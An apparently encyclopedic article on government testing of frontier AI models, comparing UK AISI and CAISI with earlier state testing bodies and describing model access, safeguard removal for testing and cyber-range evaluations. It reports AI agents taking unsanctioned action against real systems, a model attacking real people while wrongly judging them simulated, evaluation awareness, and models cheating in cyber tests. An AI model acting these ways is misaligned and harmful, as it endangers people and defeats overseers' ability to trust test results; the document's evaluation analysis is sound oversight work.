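# Government testing of frontier AI and what earlier state testing bodies show

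## State testing bodies and the new government AI evaluators

A state testing body is a public organisation that tests other people's products and reports what it finds. Governments have run such bodies since the late nineteenth century to test products such as electrical meters, artillery shells, vaccines and waterproof paint. Since 2023, several governments have set up new ones for artificial intelligence. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and both depend largely on voluntary agreements with the models' developers.

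### What a state testing body does

A testing body supplies facts and leaves others to decide what to do about them, whereas a regulator can license a product, forbid it or fine its maker. The US National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, based its policy on that division. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of NIST's own history, the Bureau's rule was to test a proprietary product only when another government agency asked. Some of those agencies were regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, which pursued misleading advertising, and others wanted to buy the product. Until 1947 the Bureau's reports on building materials carried a notice that it was a "fact-finding organization" and did not approve any material.

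The Bureau also tried not to compete with private laboratories. It left routine commodity tests to them and considered private requests only when it had unique equipment or the parties wanted a referee. Private laboratories earn their income by selling tests, often to the maker of the product, which creates a conflict of interest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict among AI evaluators who take money from the developers they assess or sell them other services.

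A company's own testers know its product best and see it first, but they work for the people who want to sell it. The British government used this as an argument for a public tester. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of UK AISI, observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading AI companies, and that nobody outside, including governments, could verify the results. The paper also argued that tests bearing on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have, a reason that applies to few ordinary products.

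Like the old Bureau, UK AISI disclaims any power of approval. It says in its founding paper that it is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe" and holds no responsibility for release decisions. Such a body's tests can still help a product win approval, as NBS's tests of a paint called Aquella did. In 1942 the Bureau's director, Lyman Briggs, agreed to test the paint at its promoter's request, a departure from policy that NIST attributes to wartime pressure. After one summer the Bureau rated two treated walls "excellent" and two "good", in a confidential report that barred any use in advertising. A second report in June 1943, which covered eight months of exposure, rated three walls "good" and one "poor". Nobody disputed the measurements, but New York City's Board of Standards and Appeals then published the first report in full, without the second, and approved the paint.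 Magazine articles praised it, and more than 20,000 people wrote to the Bureau for information.

### Three older families

National standards institutes came first, and they began by working on measurement. Germany founded the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt in Berlin in 1887. The industrialist Werner von Siemens had pressed for it and gave the land, and the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz became its first president. The electrical industry needed agreed units and someone to check that meters from different factories matched. Britain followed with the National Physical Laboratory in 1900 and the United States with the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) in 1901. Until then, American firms had often sent their instruments to Europe for calibration. The institutes also came to test finished goods, which NBS did mainly for federal agencies.

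The US Army opened Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland to test guns and shells in 1917, after the country entered the First World War, because its older range at Sandy Hook in New Jersey had become too cramped. Proving grounds run technical tests, such as whether a gun reaches its specified range or a shell explodes when it should. By the 1970s critics of the Pentagon complained that weapons passed these tests but performed worse than expected when ordinary soldiers used them, and that the services that wanted the weapons also ran the trials. In 1983 Congress responded by creating the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In an operational test, typical troops use a weapon under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The services still carry out most of these tests, while DOT&E approves the plans, watches the trials and reports to the Secretary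 of Defense and to Congress.

Medicine control laboratories began with serums, and their testing is closely tied to permission to sell. Diphtheria antitoxin, which makers drew from the blood of horses, saved many children in the 1890s, but its strength varied from batch to batch and doctors could not judge a vial by looking at it. In 1896 the Prussian state set up an institute near Berlin under the physician Paul Ehrlich to test each batch before sale, and makers could not sell a batch that failed. The institute later moved to Frankfurt and is now the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut. The American equivalent, the Hygienic Laboratory, began in 1887 as a small bacteriology laboratory in a marine hospital on Staten Island. It gained its testing role with the Biologics Control Act of 1902, which Congress passed after thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus from contaminated antitoxin. The Act required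 makers of serums and vaccines to hold a federal licence, and the laboratory tested their products.

### What an evaluation is

In AI, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help a criminal break into computers. Testers set up an isolated machine with a known security flaw, hide a file on it, and instruct the model to retrieve the file. They repeat this on many increasingly difficult machines and record how often the model succeeds. If they give older models the same tasks, they can also measure how fast the ability is growing.

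Government evaluators often report their results as comparisons. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with that of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. The open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government can use this gap as a rough estimate of how long it has between the day a dangerous ability appears in a model under a company's control and the day it is available to everyone.

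UK AISI set itself four areas to test in 2023. The first is abilities that help people do harm, including hacking and work on chemical and biological weapons. The second is effects on society, such as manipulation and bias. The third is the strength of safeguards, which testers probe by attacking them. The fourth is loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human attempts to intervene.

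Pre-deployment testing takes place before the public can use a model, so the developer can strengthen its safeguards before anyone misuses it. This matters even more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

"Frontier" has no fixed technical meaning because the models it refers to change as AI advances. Lawmakers who need a definition have based it on computing power. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applied that threshold to published estimates and found that Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both fell below it. The most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, so most governments that want to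 test one have to deal with a foreign company, which NBS rarely had to do.

### The AI bodies since 2023

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government had set up earlier in 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, according to the technology secretary's letter to a House of Lords committee (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It launched on 2 November as the AI Safety Institute. Its tasks were to evaluate advanced systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

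In February 2025 the next technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The work changed less than the new name suggests. In mid-2026 the institute still listed research on how AI systems influence people's views and on the resilience of society, alongside cyber misuse and the control of AI agents. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-deployment tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, and that several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. In July 2026 the government abolished the science and technology department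 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026).

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American body, the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, in the same week of November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The US Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department, told it to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes a later executive order that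 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". After that order, in autumn 2026, CAISI officially became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The American centre's duties have changed more than those of its British counterpart. Some of the duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are typical of a testing body. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with an emphasis on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign adversaries' systems for security holes and hidden malicious behaviour. But it is also industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and is charged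 with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. In March 2026 NIST (2026) included support for the adoption of American AI, at home and internationally, among the centre's focus areas. The old NBS helped industry enthusiastically, but it would not let a manufacturer use its name in advertising. Keeping testing separate from promotion is harder for an organisation that must do both for its country's AI products.

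The European AI Office, which the European Commission set up in early 2024, is a regulator that can also test models. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest of these models to evaluate them. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its own findings.

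Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK, including France and Japan. Many of the institutes belong to an international network, which the US Department of Commerce announced in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members first met in San Francisco that November. They compare methods, run joint exercises and publish guidance on good practice. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

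### Whether the older bodies are a fair comparison

One objection is that AI models change faster than the products earlier bodies tested. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST's announcements of its assessments. NBS's tests of water seepage through painted walls took longer than that. But older testers also knew that a result applied only to the sample tested, at the time of the test. When New York's officials asked to quote the Aquella report, Briggs warned them that he had no assurance that the paint on sale was the paint his staff had tested. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, because an AI evaluation that takes six months may describe a model that most users no longer use.

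Disagreement over what to measure is a more serious problem. The Bureau knew what a waterproof wall was, but AI evaluators often have to argue that their test measures the ability it claims to measure. Dave and colleagues collect the known ways in which a test score can mislead: developers tune their models to do well on a popular test, test questions leak into training data, and a test with "reasoning" in its title may measure something narrower. They also tried an obvious remedy, keeping the questions secret, in a simulated market of developers, testers and customers. Secrecy brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few. A simulation of this kind can only suggest what to look for in the real market, but it gives some reason to doubt that secrecy alone will solve the problem.

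Still, the older bodies also began without finished standards of measurement. Ehrlich had to work out a standard unit for the strength of antitoxin, which he published in 1897, after his institute had opened. But he could check it against a clear outcome, because an animal given toxin and serum together either lived or died. Few AI evaluations can be checked against an outcome that clear. UK AISI's founding paper acknowledged that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards work.

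AI models can also act on the world during a test. In July 2026, UK AISI and two developers each published accounts of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. UK AISI recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Standards laboratories offer little guidance on this risk, but proving grounds offer more because range officers have always had to plan for shells that land outside the range.

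The historical record is biased towards failures, because people write about testing bodies when something goes wrong. In the best-known episode in the history of NBS, the Bureau's director lost his job over unfavourable test results for AD-X2, a battery additive, until the government reinstated him. But in 1952 product testing for government buyers and regulators took up only about 1 percent of the Bureau's spending. The part for regulators, which gave rise to the AD-X2 dispute, took about $25,000, or 0.05 percent. Historians have paid less attention to the Bureau's ordinary work, although its 1923 booklet *How to Own Your Own Home* sold 100,000 copies in a week. Cases like AD-X2 are good evidence of how a testing body can fail, but they are too selective a sample to give a failure rate for AI evaluators.

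The older record is therefore a better guide to organising testing than to testing techniques. The history of testing paint and batteries does not show how to measure a model's skill at deception, but four problems recur in any public body that tests private companies' products. It has to get the product in the form that customers will use. It has to be independent of both the companies whose products it judges and the politicians who fund it. It has to recruit staff who could earn more at those companies. When it cannot find enough of them, it has to rely on contractors, who have interests of their own.

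## How a government obtains the model it tests

A government can't buy a frontier model to test before its release, the way it could buy a tin of paint or a battery additive, because the model exists only as a very large file of numbers, called weights, on the developer's computers. Unless a law requires otherwise, the developer decides which version outsiders may use, for how long, and how much of its workings they may see. These choices determine what testers can learn.

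### What a tester may receive

Black-box access, the minimum a tester can work with, means sending inputs through the developer's programming interface and reading the outputs, much as a paying customer would. This is enough to measure how often a model completes a hacking task, or how long its safeguards hold out against people trying to get round them. But if the model does not write a computer virus when asked, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or has learned to refuse. The tester also cannot find a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase sets off, except by guessing the phrase.

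Some developers also let testers read the model's reasoning, the text it writes to work through a problem before answering. Commercial services often hide this text or show only a summary. UK AISI found it useful after July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people outside a hacking test. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they trust. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and studied the model's reasoning. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Without the reasoning, the researchers would have seen the attacks but not the bad justifications. However, the reasoning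 is also model output, and the grounds it gives may not be what drives the model's behaviour.

Versions with weaker safeguards help testers tell whether a model can't do something or is refusing to. Developers block dangerous uses partly by training the model to refuse and partly by running classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations and cut some of them off. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted users. Testing Fable shows what an ordinary customer can get out of the model today, while testing Mythos comes closer to showing what the model can do, which matters if somebody later steals the weights or defeats the classifiers. Testers need both versions to measure how much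 the safeguards achieve.

UK AISI had this kind of access in the July tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the institute tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that protect the general release. But switching off classifiers does not remove refusals that come from training. To get past those, a tester needs a version the developer has trained differently, or permission to train the model further.

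White-box access lets a tester examine the model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. The tester can then look for things the model never writes down, such as whether it has recognised that it is being tested. Anthropic does this with its own models. An investigator with tools for reading activations goes through transcripts of simulated situations, and a judge model scores each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, cheema (2026) notes that 43 percent of transcripts reached that score for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. According to the post, Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes behaviour, or even whether it makes the model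 act better or worse. One way to find out would be to suppress the awareness inside the network and run the same situations again, which an outsider with black-box access cannot do.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works for simple systems, such as the statistical tools that help American courts with sentencing, where the obstacle is a trade secret. Once a model can detect an evaluation and adjust to it, Rost argues, even access to the weights and training logs is not enough. No form of access guarantees a test the model will treat as real, but Anthropic's figures came from white-box work, and without them nobody would know how large the problem is.

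CAISI and UK AISI have their deepest access to Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose internals they can examine without anyone's permission. The strongest American models are closed, so the testers depend on the access the developer offers.

Published weights do not come with training records, which cover the data, the methods and the history of earlier versions. A tester could use them to check whether test questions had leaked into the training data, or whether the developer had trained the model to do well on that type of test. The tester could also learn whether earlier versions behaved dangerously and what the developer did about it. The records do not show what the finished model can do, so they supplement testing but cannot replace it. Developers guard them closely because they describe how to build the model.

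The developer's own test results are quicker to hand over, and they can cover far more than an outsider could test in a few weeks. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, Anthropic gave it the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR relied mainly on this information and on what it already knew about trends and earlier models, and it ran a few tests of its own. Anthropic's system card then described METR's findings as consistent with the company's own assessment. This is weaker confirmation than a wholly separate test would have given, because both assessments used many of the same numbers. A tester in this position also lacks any results that the developer left out, and any evidence from experiments that the developer did not run.

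METR had ten business days of access for its own tests and could see the model's reasoning. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, takes time. In two weeks a team can run tasks it has already built, but it will struggle to write new software around the model, try many ways of prompting it and follow up an odd result. Errors from short tests are mostly underestimates, because the testers stop before they have found the best method.

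### The Cutter incident

In April 1955 a government laboratory approved batches of vaccine that contained live polio virus. The laboratory had full legal power over the manufacturers and could demand almost any record, but it had not asked for the records of batches that failed.

Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by growing the virus in monkey kidney cells and killing it with formaldehyde. For the large field trial of 1954, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the federal Laboratory of Biologics Control each tested every batch, and a manufacturer had to produce eleven batches in a row without live virus. The federal laboratory was part of the National Institutes of Health and descended from the Hygienic Laboratory. On 12 April 1955, the day the trial's success became public, the government licensed five companies to sell the vaccine, including Cutter Laboratories of Berkeley,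 California. By then it no longer required a run of consecutive batches without live virus.

For each lot it wanted to sell, a company now sent samples to the laboratory with a protocol, a written record of how it had made and tested the lot. The laboratory released most lots based on the protocols. A company did not have to report the lots it had thrown away, and Cutter had thrown away about a third of its lots after finding live virus in them.

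Knowing about those failures would have given the laboratory reason to doubt the lots that passed. The test for live virus used a sample, which can miss a few particles in a large tank. If a lot contained one live particle per litre on average, a tester who examined 0.7 litres would find none about half the time, since e<sup>−0.7</sup> is roughly 0.5. Suppose a company makes thirty lots, ten fail, and the test catches only half of the contaminated ones. About twenty lots would then be contaminated, including ten of the twenty that passed. Half of the lots on sale would contain live virus, yet every protocol the laboratory received would record a clean test. The detection rate here is only an illustration, but whenever a test misses some contamination, many failures are a reason to suspect the lots that pass.

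The laboratory did have one direct warning. Bernice Eddy, a scientist on its staff, had injected monkeys with samples from the manufacturers before the licences were issued, and some of the monkeys that received Cutter's vaccine became paralysed. She told her superior, William Workman, but her finding did not reach the committee that recommended the licences. Lack of access was therefore only part of the failure, since the laboratory did not act on evidence it already had. But a run of failed lots in Cutter's records would have made Eddy's result much harder to dismiss as a fault in one sample.

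Within two weeks, children who had received Cutter's vaccine began to fall ill, often with paralysis in the arm or leg that had been injected. The Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to recall the vaccine on 27 April. By then doctors had given it to almost 400,000 people, mostly children. Federal epidemiologists traced 260 cases of polio to the vaccine: 94 were in people who had received it, and 166 were in family or community members who had caught the virus from them. In 192 cases the disease caused paralysis, and ten people died. Many thousands more people probably had mild infections that nobody recorded.

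Scheele suspended the whole vaccination programme in early May while government scientists inspected each company's plant and records. The new rules required larger samples and better filtering, because clumps of cell debris had shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde. Companies also had to report on every lot they made, including failures, and show that they could produce good lots consistently. That year the government replaced the laboratory with a larger Division of Biologics Standards, whose work the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took over in 1972.

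Today's system, official batch release, still uses samples and protocols, as the old one did. In the United States, the FDA can require a manufacturer to send both for any lot of a licensed biological product and to keep the lot off the market until the agency releases it. In the European Union, a member state can require an official laboratory to examine each batch of many vaccines and blood products before sale. The laboratory has sixty days under EU law to check the protocol, repeat some of the most important tests on its own samples and issue a certificate that other member states recognise. In Germany, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut does this work.

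AI has no exact counterpart to a vaccine lot. Lots vary because the living cells and viruses used to make them vary, whereas every copy of a model's weights is identical. The nearest thing to a failed lot is an earlier version of a model that behaved badly in the developer's own tests. Suppose a developer finds that a model deceives its users, then trains it further and repeats the test until it passes. A government that receives only the final version sees a pass, but cannot tell whether the training removed the deception or only taught the model to pass that test. With a record of the earlier failures, it would at least know where to look. One difference favours developers, because a vaccine maker threw away a bad lot and repeated the same process, whereas a developer changes the model in response to the failure, and the change may work.

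### The American route

The United States has gained access to models in stages, all of them voluntary. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements let NIST test each company's major new models before and after release, but they did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

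The Trump administration kept the agreements but renegotiated them to reflect its own priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with the two companies were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public account of these terms. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release, and by the time of the announcement it had completed more than forty evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part, which matters for nuclear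 or biological questions where the relevant facts are secret. The announcement does not specify what developers must provide, and it does not mention model internals, training records or a minimum period of access.

A second route, with different people in charge, followed a month later, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies first develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, along with a threshold. A developer may then ask the government whether a model it is building crosses that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides after consulting other officials. A model above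 the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".

The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30 days therefore come before this limited release, not necessarily before the public one. A developer that offers only five days would still be within the order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in industry had wanted 14.

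The order also relies on developers to ask whether their models are above the threshold. If a developer never asks, its model is not covered. The threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order gives NIST only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce.

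The order rules out using these provisions to create a licence or a mandatory check before release. Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, and Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as an invitation that laboratories may decline. CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it as of 10 September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Classifying the hacking test is reasonable, because publishing it would show developers what to train for and attackers what to look for. Secrecy about the terms of access is harder to justify, since outsiders cannot tell whether 30 days is the normal period or a rare maximum.

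American officials have also begun to use their position to decide who else may see a model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain's testers soon faced the same problem.

### British access and European powers

UK AISI has no legal right to any model, but leading developers have voluntarily let it test theirs before release. This access has made the institute one of the best-informed public bodies on frontier AI. It received a version of Mythos 5 that most customers could not get.

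The arrangement broke down in September 2026. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The company announced that the model was available only to certain American organisations for the time being. METR, a private American organisation, had already had access to the model for ten days.

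The cause became clearer later that month, when Politico revealed that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official said the policy applied "because they're American companies". The government's stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle as *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and the reports suggested that UK AISI would not test these either, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new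 AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The interruption was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again share unreleased models with Britain. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news and added that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had yet commented. According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the reversal followed private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. UK AISI regained access on the same voluntary basis as before. Narayan was preparing new legal duties, but these would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches.

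The European AI Office, by contrast, can demand access. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, which includes the Office, to request the documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any other information it needs to check that they comply with the Act. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

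These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. A developer that supplies misleading information or refuses access to the model risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to tell how the Commission will use these powers, or how far "appropriate technical means" will extend into a model's internals.

On paper, the European powers go further than the American or British arrangements. Article 91 could cover a developer's failed tests, which the American laboratory did not ask for in 1955. But neither article requires a developer to submit each new model for testing before release, as a vaccine maker submits each batch. The Office has to give reasons for a request, and it may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. This process suits an investigation into a model that is already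 causing concern, but it is too slow for routine testing in the weeks before a launch, when a developer can most easily fix what the testers find. The Office, too, would probably need developers to cooperate for routine testing.

### Whether voluntary access is enough

The main argument for voluntary access is what it has produced. CAISI's forty evaluations included unreleased models and versions with their safeguards removed, though no law required developers to provide them. Developers also benefit, because governments know things about weapons and enemy hackers that companies do not. A legal duty might lead developers to provide only what the law lists. Legislators would have to write that list in advance, while an agreement can change with the next model. NIST describes its agreements as flexible enough to respond to rapid advances.

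The Cutter incident gives this argument some support, because the government's power to compel disclosure did not prevent it. The government could have withheld Cutter's licence and had ample authority to ask for more records, but it asked for the wrong ones. A voluntary tester that receives the developer's failed results may learn more than a regulator that can compel only the successful ones.

Access that a developer can withdraw affects a tester even while it continues. A body that needs access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one, accept a shorter test, or avoid requests that might annoy the developer. A laboratory that receives vaccine samples by law does not face this incentive. No public evidence shows that UK AISI or CAISI has behaved this way, though outsiders would find it hard to detect. Voluntary schemes also let developers refuse testing,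 and those with something to hide are the most likely to do so. The Congressional Research Service notes that under Executive Order 14409, major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

The events of September 2026 are evidence that a foreign tester depends on the country where the models are built. They are often told as proof that voluntary access fails, but the companies withdrew because their own government asked them to, not to escape a bad result. A British law requiring access would have left them caught between two governments. Britain could have threatened to keep the models off its market, though that would have hurt its own businesses. A legal right to access would have given the companies more to lose by refusing, but it would not have removed Britain's dependence on the United States. American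 law can reach the developers, so for CAISI the choice between voluntary and compulsory access is a real one.

Even developers willing to cooperate have serious reasons to limit access. Model weights are their most valuable asset, and every extra copy is another target for thieves. Training records could help a competitor. Testing before release takes time, and rivals release new models every few weeks. The order of June 2026 reflects these concerns by making government access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems will also attract attackers if they hold sensitive details of many companies' models.

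The security argument is weaker than it first appears. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told the Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, according to Butcher. If so, the weights are already at risk, and the argument depends on how much risk a government test adds. A tester can do white-box work without copying the weights by running its own tools on the developer's computers and taking away only the results, though the developer may then be able to watch what the tester tries. Trade secrets are also a familiar problem, since vaccine makers have long given regulators their manufacturing methods in confidence.

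Despite these concerns, a tester can still disclose what access it had. METR did so for Mythos 5.1, including the number of benchmarks and the days of access. If CAISI and UK AISI attached a similar list to every result they publish, including what they requested but did not receive, developers would reveal no secrets but would find it harder to refuse requests quietly.

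## How a government evaluation is run and what its numbers mean

To test a model, a government has to turn a general worry, such as whether the model could help criminals break into companies, into tasks that produce a number. UK AISI's 2026 tests of hacking ability are a good example because the institute published how many attempts each model had, how much computing it could use and what the tests left out. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April.

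### From a worry to a task

UK AISI concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. For each risk, its staff need tasks that resemble what a malicious person would have to do. For hacking, they began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute now has 95 of these tasks at four difficulty levels.

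A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to complete dozens of steps in sequence across many machines. UK AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. SpecterOps, the security firm that published *Cyber Ranges for AI*, helped design and build them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about twenty machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

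### Setting up the model

Testers run a range inside a sandbox, a set of virtual machines closed off from their other systems. A language model only produces text, so they also need a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the results to the model. In UK AISI's setup, according to LLM Pentest Papers, a website that summarises research on AI hacking, the model controls an attacker's computer with standard hacking tools. It reads the result of each command and chooses the next without human help until it finishes or uses up its budget.

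The budget is a number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at the range. A run that long exceeds what a model can process at once. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's account of tests from March 2026, describes a tool that condenses the earlier history so that the model can continue.

Small choices in elicitation can change a score. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American body CAISI gave the Chinese model mathematics problems with its developer's instruction on how to lay out the answer. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that instruction. CAISI also reproduced two of the developer's published scores before relying on its own set-up, which was sensible because a tester could otherwise mistake its own configuration error for a weakness in the model.

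In the same assessment, CAISI ran the American models with their classifiers switched off but their trained refusals in place, so some of the models' failures may be refusals.

### Scoring the attempts

A computer can score a capture-the-flag task, because the model either produces the hidden text or does not. On a range, testers count the steps completed and the attempts that reach the end. They also need to read the transcripts, the records of everything the model wrote and did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a check of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in the models' use of tools, both of which lower a score for reasons other than lack of skill.

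Some successes are misleading too. A model that passes a test by finding a shortcut the designers overlooked has shown some ability, but perhaps not the one they meant to measure. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a cyber range called The Last Ones. Three months later, the British and American institutes used the same range to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

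| Model | Published | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |
| The strongest US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

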